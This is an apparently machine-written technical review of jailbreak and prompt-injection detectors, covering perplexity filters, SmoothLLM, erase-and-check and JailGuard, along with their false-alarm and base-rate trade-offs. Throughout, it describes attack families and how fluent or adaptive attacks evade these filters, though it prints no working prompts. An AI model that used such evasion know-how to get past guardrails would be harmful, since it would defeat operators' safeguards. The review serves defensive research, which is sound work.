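# Detecting jailbreak prompts with and without training: existing guardrails and the case for using the model's own signals

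## What a jailbreak detector does and what counts as training

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a large language model answer a request that its safety training would have it refuse. A jailbreak detector is software that tries to recognise such inputs. It gives each prompt a numerical score, and if the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the prompt or passes it to a slower check. The language model being protected is called the target model. A detector is one kind of guardrail, which is a check outside the target model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) that allows or blocks a prompt or a response. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), divides guardrails by whether they act before the prompt reaches the target model, while the model processes it, or after the model has produced an answer.

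*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports that most guardrails in production are themselves language models. They typically have 7 to 12 billion parameters and have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled safety data. Every request therefore has to wait for a second model to run, and every policy change requires new labelled data and further training. A detector that reads the target model's own computation might avoid both problems, since the target model has to process the prompt anyway.

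### From prompt to next token

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their result to the running list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

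$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state, also called its activation, after layer $\ell$. After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (LN, for layer normalisation), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that yields one number per vocabulary entry, and applies the softmax function, which converts those numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

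$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a detector could read 131,072 numbers per token, or about 26 million for a 200-token prompt. Many detectors keep only the hidden state at the last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that can combine information from the whole prompt.

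The target model's own signals are its hidden states, token probabilities, answers and gradients. Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each weight, or in the prompt, would alter the probability of a chosen output. Computing them takes a backward pass through the network, which ordinary use of the model does not need.

A model trained only on internet text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers then train it to refuse. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) names the two usual methods. In safety-oriented instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. Both methods adjust the same weights the model uses for everything else, so they make the opening words of a refusal far more likely after a harmful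 request, but they don't put any topic strictly off limits.

The probability that a model refuses a harmful request varies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 plainly worded harmful requests 100 times each at an ordinary sampling setting. A judge model counted a success for half of the requests, although some of the outputs were incoherent. A jailbreak prompt deliberately exploits this variability by keeping the harmful request and changing its context until an answer becomes more probable than a refusal.

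### Attack families

Researchers group jailbreak prompts into attack families by how attackers make them. Optimised suffixes are strings, often unreadable, that a search algorithm tunes and appends to the request. Role-play templates place the request inside a story or assign the model a character who would comply. In machine rewriting, another language model rephrases the request, often over several rounds. Translation and encoding put the request into a language or code that safety training covered only lightly. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages, each of which may look innocent.

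In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), where people competed to break a model's safeguards, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51.0% of the dialogues. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the jailbreak families, at 9.4%.

Different families of jailbreaks leave different traces. An unreadable suffix is unusual text regardless of the request it follows. A role-play prompt can be entirely fluent English, and the last message of a multi-turn attack may contain nothing harmful. A detector that does well on one family may therefore be detecting a feature specific to that family rather than one common to jailbreaks in general.

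Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should look for the attacker's wrapping or the harmful request inside it. Lin and colleagues give plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts the same label, because both carry malicious intent. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, counts a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. On such prompts, every dedicated jailbreak detector in the evaluation had a mean false-alarm rate above 25%. An operator who treats the wrapper itself as a sign of hostility would call many of those alarms correct. Still, blocking a request for a bread recipe in a jailbreak template protects nobody, because safety training does not teach a model to refuse bread recipes.

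### Where the signal comes from and what someone has to fit

Descriptions of detectors often conflate where the signal comes from with what someone has to fit before the detector works. The signal may come from the text alone, the target model, or another model. The fitted component may be a threshold, a reference bank (a stored set of labelled prompts to compare with each new one), a small classifier (called a probe when its input is a model's hidden states), or an entire model. For example, the "model-based" class in the survey by Wang and colleagues includes both fine-tuned classifiers and statistical scores that need only a threshold.

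Detectors that read only text can work with or without training. The simplest is a regular-expression filter, which searches the text for fixed patterns. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, also use only text, but fit a logistic regression to word frequencies. They study prompt injection, a related problem in which adversarial text tries to override an application's instructions.

Other detectors use a second model. One baseline in *SALLIE* (2026) measures each prompt's perplexity, roughly how improbable the text is, under the small model GPT-2. One branch of kNNGuard encodes each prompt with a separate sentence encoder and looks up its nearest neighbours in a labelled bank. The survey also lists a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on embeddings from an existing model, and Prompt Guard, a small language model that its makers fine-tuned as a classifier.

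Some detectors take their signals from the target model. Gradient Cuff measures how steeply the model's tendency to refuse rises or falls when the prompt changes slightly, and compares the result with a threshold. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with stored reference gradients. A linear probe classifies the model's hidden states.

| Source of the signal | Nothing, or a threshold only | Reference bank | Small classifier or probe | Whole model |
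|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Regular-expression filter | – | Logistic regression on word frequencies | – |
| Another model | Perplexity under GPT-2 | kNNGuard's sentence-encoder branch | Random forest on embeddings | Prompt Guard |
| Target model | Gradient Cuff | GradSafe | Linear probe on hidden states | – |

Detectors in the first two columns are training-free, meaning nobody fits any weights. Those in the last two are trained guardrails. The bottom-right cell is empty because retraining the target model changes how often it refuses without producing a separate score. To compare such models with detectors, *SafeDream* (2026) had to count a refusal as a detection. Training a whole model on text moves a top-row detector to the row below. A list of known attack texts could fill the remaining empty cell, though it would catch little besides copies of those texts.

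Papers differ on what counts as training. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) calls its system training-free. The system fits no weights by gradient descent, but it needs a bank of labelled prompts, with 50 allowed and 50 rejected in the configuration that Ronchetti describes. *TrajGuard* (2026) also calls its system training-free, though it relies on reference distributions from curated datasets. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the term even more loosely. Its system takes hidden states from an existing safeguard model and separates them into features with sparse autoencoders, which are also neural networks. Others had already trained both the safeguard model and the autoencoders.

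"Zero-shot" is more confusing, because it is used for detectors both with and without training. Lin and colleagues use it to mean that the training data contains no jailbreak templates, but their detector, ALERT, still includes two small classifiers trained on labelled harmless and harmful prompts. The official GradSafe configuration is also called zero-shot, but in that case the term means that the detector uses reference gradients instead of any training.

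A "training-free" detector can still need labelled prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used the same 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts for two detectors. MTK, which works on hidden states, stores these prompts as a reference bank, while a linear probe fits its weights to them. MTK also fits an isolation forest, an anomaly detector made of random trees, so it is a borderline case of a training-free detector. The contents of the bank affected detection much as training data does, and choosing them involves many of the same choices as training, though it is faster and takes fewer examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with prompts modelled on one suffix attack and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3-8B, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

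### The metrics

Write $s(x)$ for the score of prompt $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. Two rates describe the detector at that threshold:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr\big(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ is a jailbreak prompt}\big)$$

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\big(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ is harmless}\big)$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ raises both. Calibration means choosing $\tau$, usually by scoring a set of harmless prompts and setting $\tau$ so that an agreed share of them score above it. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target FPR of 1%, ten prompts score above $\tau$.

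Even a detector with nothing else to fit needs a calibrated threshold, and the result depends on the prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK to a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on curated instructions from the Dolly dataset. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the target model.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a random jailbreak prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

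$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{jailbreak}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(x_{\text{jailbreak}}) = s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can badly mislead anyone who wants to deploy one. Suppose every prompt in some attack family scores above 93% of harmless prompts and below the remaining 7%. The AUROC is 0.93, which looks excellent, but at an FPR of 5% the detector catches none of the attacks.

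Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly the same result in their tests. Against one family of suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a measured FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Across twelve attack families and four target models, none of the four detectors that read internal signals had a mean TPR above 41.6% at the 1% setting, although mean AUROC was as high as 0.962. The tests used published attacks that were not designed to avoid these detectors. Attacks are harder to detect when they come from an adaptive attacker, who knows of the detector and changes the attack to avoid it.

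Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that pass both the guardrail and the target model and yield a harmful answer. A low ASR may therefore reflect a good detector or a target model that would have refused anyway. For that reason, Wang and colleagues also report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, regardless of how the target model responds. For a prompt detector, this is one minus the TPR.

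Another weakness of ASR is that it depends on how answers are judged to be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into low-resource languages on three models. The ASR was 96.0% when they checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when an evaluator model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They also reviewed 50 selected answers from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

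ASR also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. Two ASR figures are comparable only if the judge and the number of attempts match.

### When attacks are rare

When an alarm goes off, an operator needs to know how likely it is to be right. None of these metrics measures that, because it also depends on how common attacks are. If a service receives one million prompts and 100 of them are jailbreak prompts, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is right.

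The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of prompts that are attacks, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A better TPR hardly helps: a detector that caught every attack would add ten true alarms to the pile. To make half the alarms real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000. The argument is older than language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made it about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems.

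Measurements on a related task agree. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector for AI agents that an attacker has taken over, which had an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks. The formula gives a precision of 0.4% when one case in a thousand is an attack. Precision also depended on the type of harmless case. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

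How much harm false alarms do depends on the attack rate and on what an alarm triggers. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, the detector in the worked example would produce 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, which a team could manage. Even at the example's original attack rate, if an alarm only sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate check, that check has to examine about ten thousand prompts instead of a million. If an alarm triggers a refusal, the system refuses one in every hundred harmless requests.

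### Who can read the model's own signals

Gradients and hidden states exist only on the machine that runs the model. The model's developer can read them, and so can anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model. A customer who uses a closed model through an API (a paid connection that takes in text and returns text) sees only the answers and, where the provider exposes them, some token probabilities. The customer could run the prompt through a downloaded model, but the signal would then come from that model, whose safety training may be quite different from the target's.

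A company that serves its own closed model has all the access it needs to run a detector that reads the model's internal signals. The literature tends to present the need for this access as a limit on the methods themselves. TrajGuard's limitations section, for instance, restricts its deployment to open-weight models, but that restriction applies only to outsiders. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a design for running models on encrypted data, relies on the company's access. The server typically owns the model, so it can compute on the internal signals even when encryption hides their values. Most outside researchers have only a customer's access to closed models, so they test on models they can download. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, used four open-weight target models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024.

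## Perplexity filters

In 2023 Zou and colleagues released Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The suffixes mix word fragments, punctuation and bits of code, and read as gibberish. Language models learn from ordinary text, so they give such strings a very low probability. A perplexity filter turns that low probability into a high score and flags every prompt that scores above a threshold.

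### How averaging hides a suffix

For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the model's probability for token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if 20 tokens were equally likely.

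Suppose that each token of a fluent request has a negative log-probability of 3, which is a probability of about 5%. Each token of a 20-token gibberish suffix has a negative log-probability of 8, or about one in 3,000. The scores are then as follows:

| Prompt | Tokens | Average negative log-probability | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent request alone | 80 | 3.0 | 20 | 20 |
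| 10-token request with suffix | 30 | 6.3 | 563 | 2,981 |
| 80-token request with suffix | 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 2,981 |
| 980-token request with suffix | 1,000 | 3.1 | 22 | 2,981 |

The suffix is the same in the last three rows, but the fluent tokens around it lower the average. At 1,000 tokens, the suffix raises the whole-prompt score only from 20 to 22. Plenty of harmless text scores higher. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. A whole-prompt threshold low enough to catch the 100-token attack would also flag that sentence.

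A windowed filter avoids the dilution by cutting the prompt into short chunks, computing the perplexity of each and keeping the highest. A 20-token suffix fills at least one 10-token chunk wherever the cuts fall, so that chunk's score doesn't depend on the length of the request.

However, a long harmless prompt is more likely to trigger a false alarm than a short one, because a single odd chunk is enough. If each harmless chunk had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 100 chunks would trigger a false alarm about 9.5% of the time. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token instead of each chunk, and uses the neighbouring tokens to locate a continuous improbable stretch.

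### The first two filters

For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran GCG for 50 hours against Vicuna-7B, an open model, and collected 1,407 machine-made prompts built on 67 harmful requests. They added 79 human-written jailbreak prompts for GPT-4 and about 175,000 harmless prompts from conversation, question-answering, instruction and coding datasets. They used GPT-2 to compute all the perplexities.

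Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some of the rest still contained the algorithm's starting string, a row of twenty exclamation marks. Those scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, and the researchers did not count them as attacks. All the other prompts scored above 200.

A filter using perplexity alone would flag some harmless prompts, which scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, while a GCG prompt is always fairly long because it contains a complete request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

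The comparison used the F2 score, which combines precision and TPR and gives TPR more weight. A perplexity threshold of 400 alone scored 83.3%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%, and the classifier scored 94.2%. Based on these scores, the classifier flagged about one of about 26,000 harmless test prompts, while the threshold of 400 flagged roughly 250, or 1%, which is still too high when attacks are rare.

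One of the earliest perplexity detectors was therefore a tiny trained guardrail that needed labelled attacks. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. However, those attacks came from the same GCG run as the training examples, so the result is weak evidence about how well it detects suffixes made in other ways. The rule that an attack is both long and improbable may hold for GCG suffixes but not for optimised suffixes in general.

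Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, fitted only a threshold. They used five open chat models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, each of which computed the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter is therefore designed to pass all of these requests, leaving the target model to refuse them, and to detect only the text an attacker adds around a request.

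Perplexity filtering worked almost perfectly against GCG. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, another open model. At most 1% of the attack prompts passed the plain filter on any model, and the windowed filter, with ten-token windows, caught all of them.

Jain and colleagues then ran both filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chat models. The plain filter rejected 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. Rates varied widely by model. The plain filter rejected 2.7% on Falcon and 11.1% on Vicuna, and the windowed filter reached 16.2% on Guanaco. One likely reason for these rejections is that the filters were calibrated on AdvBench, whose short English commands resemble one another, while ordinary instructions are more varied. Calibrating on harmless prompts would have set the false-positive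 rate in advance, though the filters might then have caught fewer attacks. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting about one harmless prompt in ten untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

### Fluent attacks and odd-looking harmless prompts

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, regardless of what the text asks for. A language model trained on fiction and instructions easily predicts the text of a role-play jailbreak. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

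Newer target models have not changed this. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A perplexity filter with ten-token windows, run at five thresholds, flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The sample is smaller than it looks because the records repeat the same 100 prompts across models and thresholds. But the reason for the failure is general. The prompts scored at or below the perplexity range of harmless text, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless traffic.

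A filter could instead flag low perplexity, on the assumption that long, fluent prompts are suspicious. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a detector in the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a rule that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which indicate long, predictable prompts. At the default threshold, the rule caught 31.19% of jailbreak prompts in a mixed dataset, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. Many of the false alarms were prompts that resembled system instructions, which are also long and fluent. At these rates, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 240 would be correct.

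The toolkit's other rule looks for gibberish at the beginning or end of a prompt. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so the detection rate was guaranteed. The false-positive rate is more informative, though it comes from mostly English text. NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms from both rules on other languages and on code.

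Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity among harmless prompts containing code, mathematical expressions, foreign words, misspellings or irregular symbols. URLs also raise perplexity, because the preceding text doesn't make their exact characters likely. Scores are especially unstable for short prompts, because one surprising token makes up a large share of the average. Changing "good" to "goodd" in the film example raises the perplexity from 137 to 1,045, above the best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data. Some one-word messages, such as "hi" and "continue", had no defined perplexity because they contain no earlier token to predict from.

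These errors would be more common than average for some users, such as programmers who paste in error logs and people who write in a language that the scoring model predicts poorly. Calibrating the threshold on English conversation would hide this difference.

### Attackers who keep perplexity low

An adaptive attacker can search for a suffix that is both effective and probable. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises. The search algorithm could not achieve both aims at once. The adapted attack could nearly always pass the plain filter, but only about 20% of its prompts passed the windowed one, and by that point it succeeded about as often as the harmful request with no suffix.

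Jain and colleagues pointed out that this result depended on the search algorithms of 2023 and on a fixed computing budget. Attack methods have since improved. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint that many newer attacks already satisfy. Detectors have changed in response. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes a method based on entropy, which measures how widely the model's predictions spread over possible tokens, and uses plain and windowed perplexity as baselines.

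The most detailed test of a perplexity filter on a commercial model concerns indirect prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaking. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's experiments with malicious instructions hidden in data that Gemini retrieves, such as an email. The user is innocent, and the attacker wants the model to leak private information. The filter scores only the retrieved text, so the rest of the conversation can't dilute the signal as it can with a jailbreak prompt.

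Shi and colleagues tested the filter against three automated attacks. Beam Search produces a suffix of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write natural language. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks. A window of 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms in their data, whereas Jain and colleagues had found 10 tokens best on average. The best window length depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

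On Gemini 2.0, the filter did much worse at the same false-positive rate. The first two columns below show results for attacks optimised against the undefended model. For the last column, Shi and colleagues reran the attacks with the filter in place.

| Attack | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | ASR with filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
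| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The Beam Search row and the earlier result on Gemini 1.5 measure different things, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The earlier experiment measured the share of attack strings that the filter detected. The later one reports the ASR of the single most successful string, and a filter that blocks three strings out of four still fails if the attacker can reuse the fourth. The later experiment also used calendar entries instead of emails.

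Oddly, two of the three adaptive attacks did worse than the originals. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gave the search a poor signal to optimise, which made good strings harder to find without making them rarer. An attacker can use whichever version works better, so the filter's protection against TAP is the 0.2 points in the middle column, not the 37.6 points the adaptive result suggests.

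### Which model computes the perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, and NVIDIA's toolkit uses the larger GPT-2 Large. Jain and colleagues used the target model, so their score is one of the target's own signals. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), defences more commonly use a separate model, because a single scoring model gives the same measure for every target.

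Computing perplexity with a separate model adds work to each request. NVIDIA measured an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. Using the target model avoids most of that work. Answering requires next-token probabilities only at the prompt's last position, so to compute the prompt's perplexity, the server must also apply the final matrix $W_U$ at the earlier positions. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, that matrix holds about 2% of the weights. Shi and colleagues also expect little or no extra computation if the provider implements the filter properly. The score is ready before the model produces the first token of its answer.

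Perplexity has the same limitations as any of the model's own signals. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a perplexity filter only on Llama-3-8B, because the filter needed access to the model's internal states. Perplexities from different models are also not comparable, according to the N-gram study, partly because models split text into different tokens. An operator who replaces the target model therefore has to recalibrate the threshold.

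Neither of the 2023 papers scored the same prompts with both the target model and a separate one, so we can't tell from them which detects jailbreaks better. There is little reason to expect a large difference, because GPT-2 had no safety training and its perplexities still separated most GCG prompts from ordinary text. Computing perplexity with the target model avoids running a second model, but it measures the same property of the text, and the result would be much the same if the target had never been trained to refuse anything.

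## Perturbing the prompt or asking the model to judge it

A target model's answers depend on its safety training in a way that perplexity does not, and anyone with API access can read them. Some detectors change the prompt slightly and check whether the answer changes. Others ask a model whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Both approaches require extra runs of a language model but no training.

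### Voting over altered copies

GCG suffixes are brittle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could push success below 1%. This is probably because the search tunes the suffix token by token, and changing a character usually changes the tokens around it.

SmoothLLM builds a defence on this brittleness:

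1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, randomly alter $q$% of the characters, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous stretch.
3. Run the target model on every copy, and have a judge decide whether each answer complies with a harmful request. The judge can be as simple as a list of refusal phrases.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random answer from the winning side.

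Write $Q_j$ for the $j$-th altered copy and $J(Q_j)$ for the judge's verdict on its answer, which is 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The vote goes to "jailbreak" if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(Q_j) > \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the target model refuses four of five copies and complies with the fifth. The average is 0.2, so the user receives one of the four refusals.

The benefit of voting depends on $\alpha$, the chance that the attack fails on a single altered copy. For an odd number of copies, the chance that the defence holds is

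$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

| Chance that the attack fails on one copy | Defence holds, 1 copy | 5 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Voting makes the usual result of a single alteration more likely, so if most altered copies still work as jailbreaks, adding copies weakens the defence. This is a risk with fluent attacks, because a role-play prompt is still readable with a few typos. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary prose, it cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

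Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one. That result is reassuring about suffix attacks, but an attacker who writes fluent prompts has less need to adapt.

The defence has to spread its changes over the whole prompt because the position of a suffix, if there is one, is unknown. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 95 were suffix. At $q = 10$%, about nine of the 16 altered characters fall in the suffix and the other seven damage the request itself. The changes also damage harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. An operator could avoid this loss by using the vote only to detect attacks and answering the original prompt if it passes, which takes one more call to the model. *Defending Large Language Models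 against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the trade-off for character changes as unfavourable and proposes rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

### Erasing tokens, with a guarantee

SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee depends on the assumption that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of its characters change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how the attack works. Its procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of $d$, and runs a safety filter on the original prompt and every shortened version. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

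The proof takes two lines. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the filter flags text $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_{-i}$ be $x$ without its last $i$ tokens. Erase-and-check computes

$$E(x) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} f(x_{-i})$$

If an attacker appends a suffix $a$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of the shortened versions is $P$ itself, so $E(P + a) \ge f(P)$. If the filter catches a harmful request without a suffix, erase-and-check also catches it with any suffix of at most $d$ tokens.

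The filter can be trained or training-free. Kumar and colleagues first prompted Llama 2 to classify text as harmful or not. It caught 92% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, so the guaranteed detection rate is also 92%. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled prompts, and it caught all 120 of its harmful test requests. Its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts so that it would not treat a sentence cut off halfway as suspicious. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. The trained filter also ran up to 20 times faster.

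A false-positive rate of 2% or 3% is high when attacks are rare. The rate also tends to grow with $d$, because each additional shortened version can trigger a false alarm, as each additional chunk can in a windowed perplexity filter.

The guarantee also covers only text that the attacker adds. Kumar and colleagues extend it to a block inserted anywhere in the prompt and to tokens scattered throughout the prompt, but these versions need far more checks. If the attacker translates, encodes or paraphrases the request, the prompt no longer contains the original wording to recover. A role-play template leaves the wording intact but can run to hundreds of tokens, well beyond the 20 or 30 in these experiments.

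Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version without the guarantee. It used the DistilBERT filter to check a random 30% of the shortened versions of each prompt, and caught over 90% of GCG-style attacks on that filter in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### Comparing the answers with one another

SmoothLLM checks for harmful answers or refusals, so it can miss prompt injections, where the attacker may want an innocent-looking answer such as "Not spam". *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead creates eight altered versions of the prompt and measures how much the target model's answers to them differ in meaning.

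JailGuard converts each answer into a vector and computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair. It then rescales each answer's row of similarities to sum to one, and compares the rows using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m S_{im}}, \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

If any $D_{ij}$ reaches the threshold, which was 0.02 for text prompts on GPT-3.5, JailGuard flags the prompt.

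Suppose two of three answers are refusals with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third is a harmful answer with a similarity of 0.3 to each refusal. The refusals' rows are (1, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, 1, 0.3), and the harmful answer's row is (0.3, 0.3, 1). The divergence between the two refusals is 0.005, well below the threshold. The divergence between the first refusal and the harmful answer is 0.51, so JailGuard raises an alarm. If the target model refuses all the versions, the answers agree, so a separate rule flags any prompt whose answers all contain refusal phrases.

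JailGuard fits no weights, but Zhang and colleagues did tune it on labelled attacks, using 70% of their dataset to choose which alterations to combine and how often to apply each. The mixture they chose combines punctuation insertion, translation into another language and back, and random insertions concentrated in sentences that repeat the prompt's most frequent words. They recommend retuning these settings for each target system.

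JailGuard classified 86.14% of text prompts correctly. Flagging nothing would have scored 60%, because 60% of the prompts were harmless. Accuracy on harmless prompts was above 80%, so JailGuard could have wrongly flagged nearly one in five of them. Some false alarms seem unavoidable with this approach, because a harmless request for a short story can produce eight quite different stories.

### Adding noise to bring back a refusal

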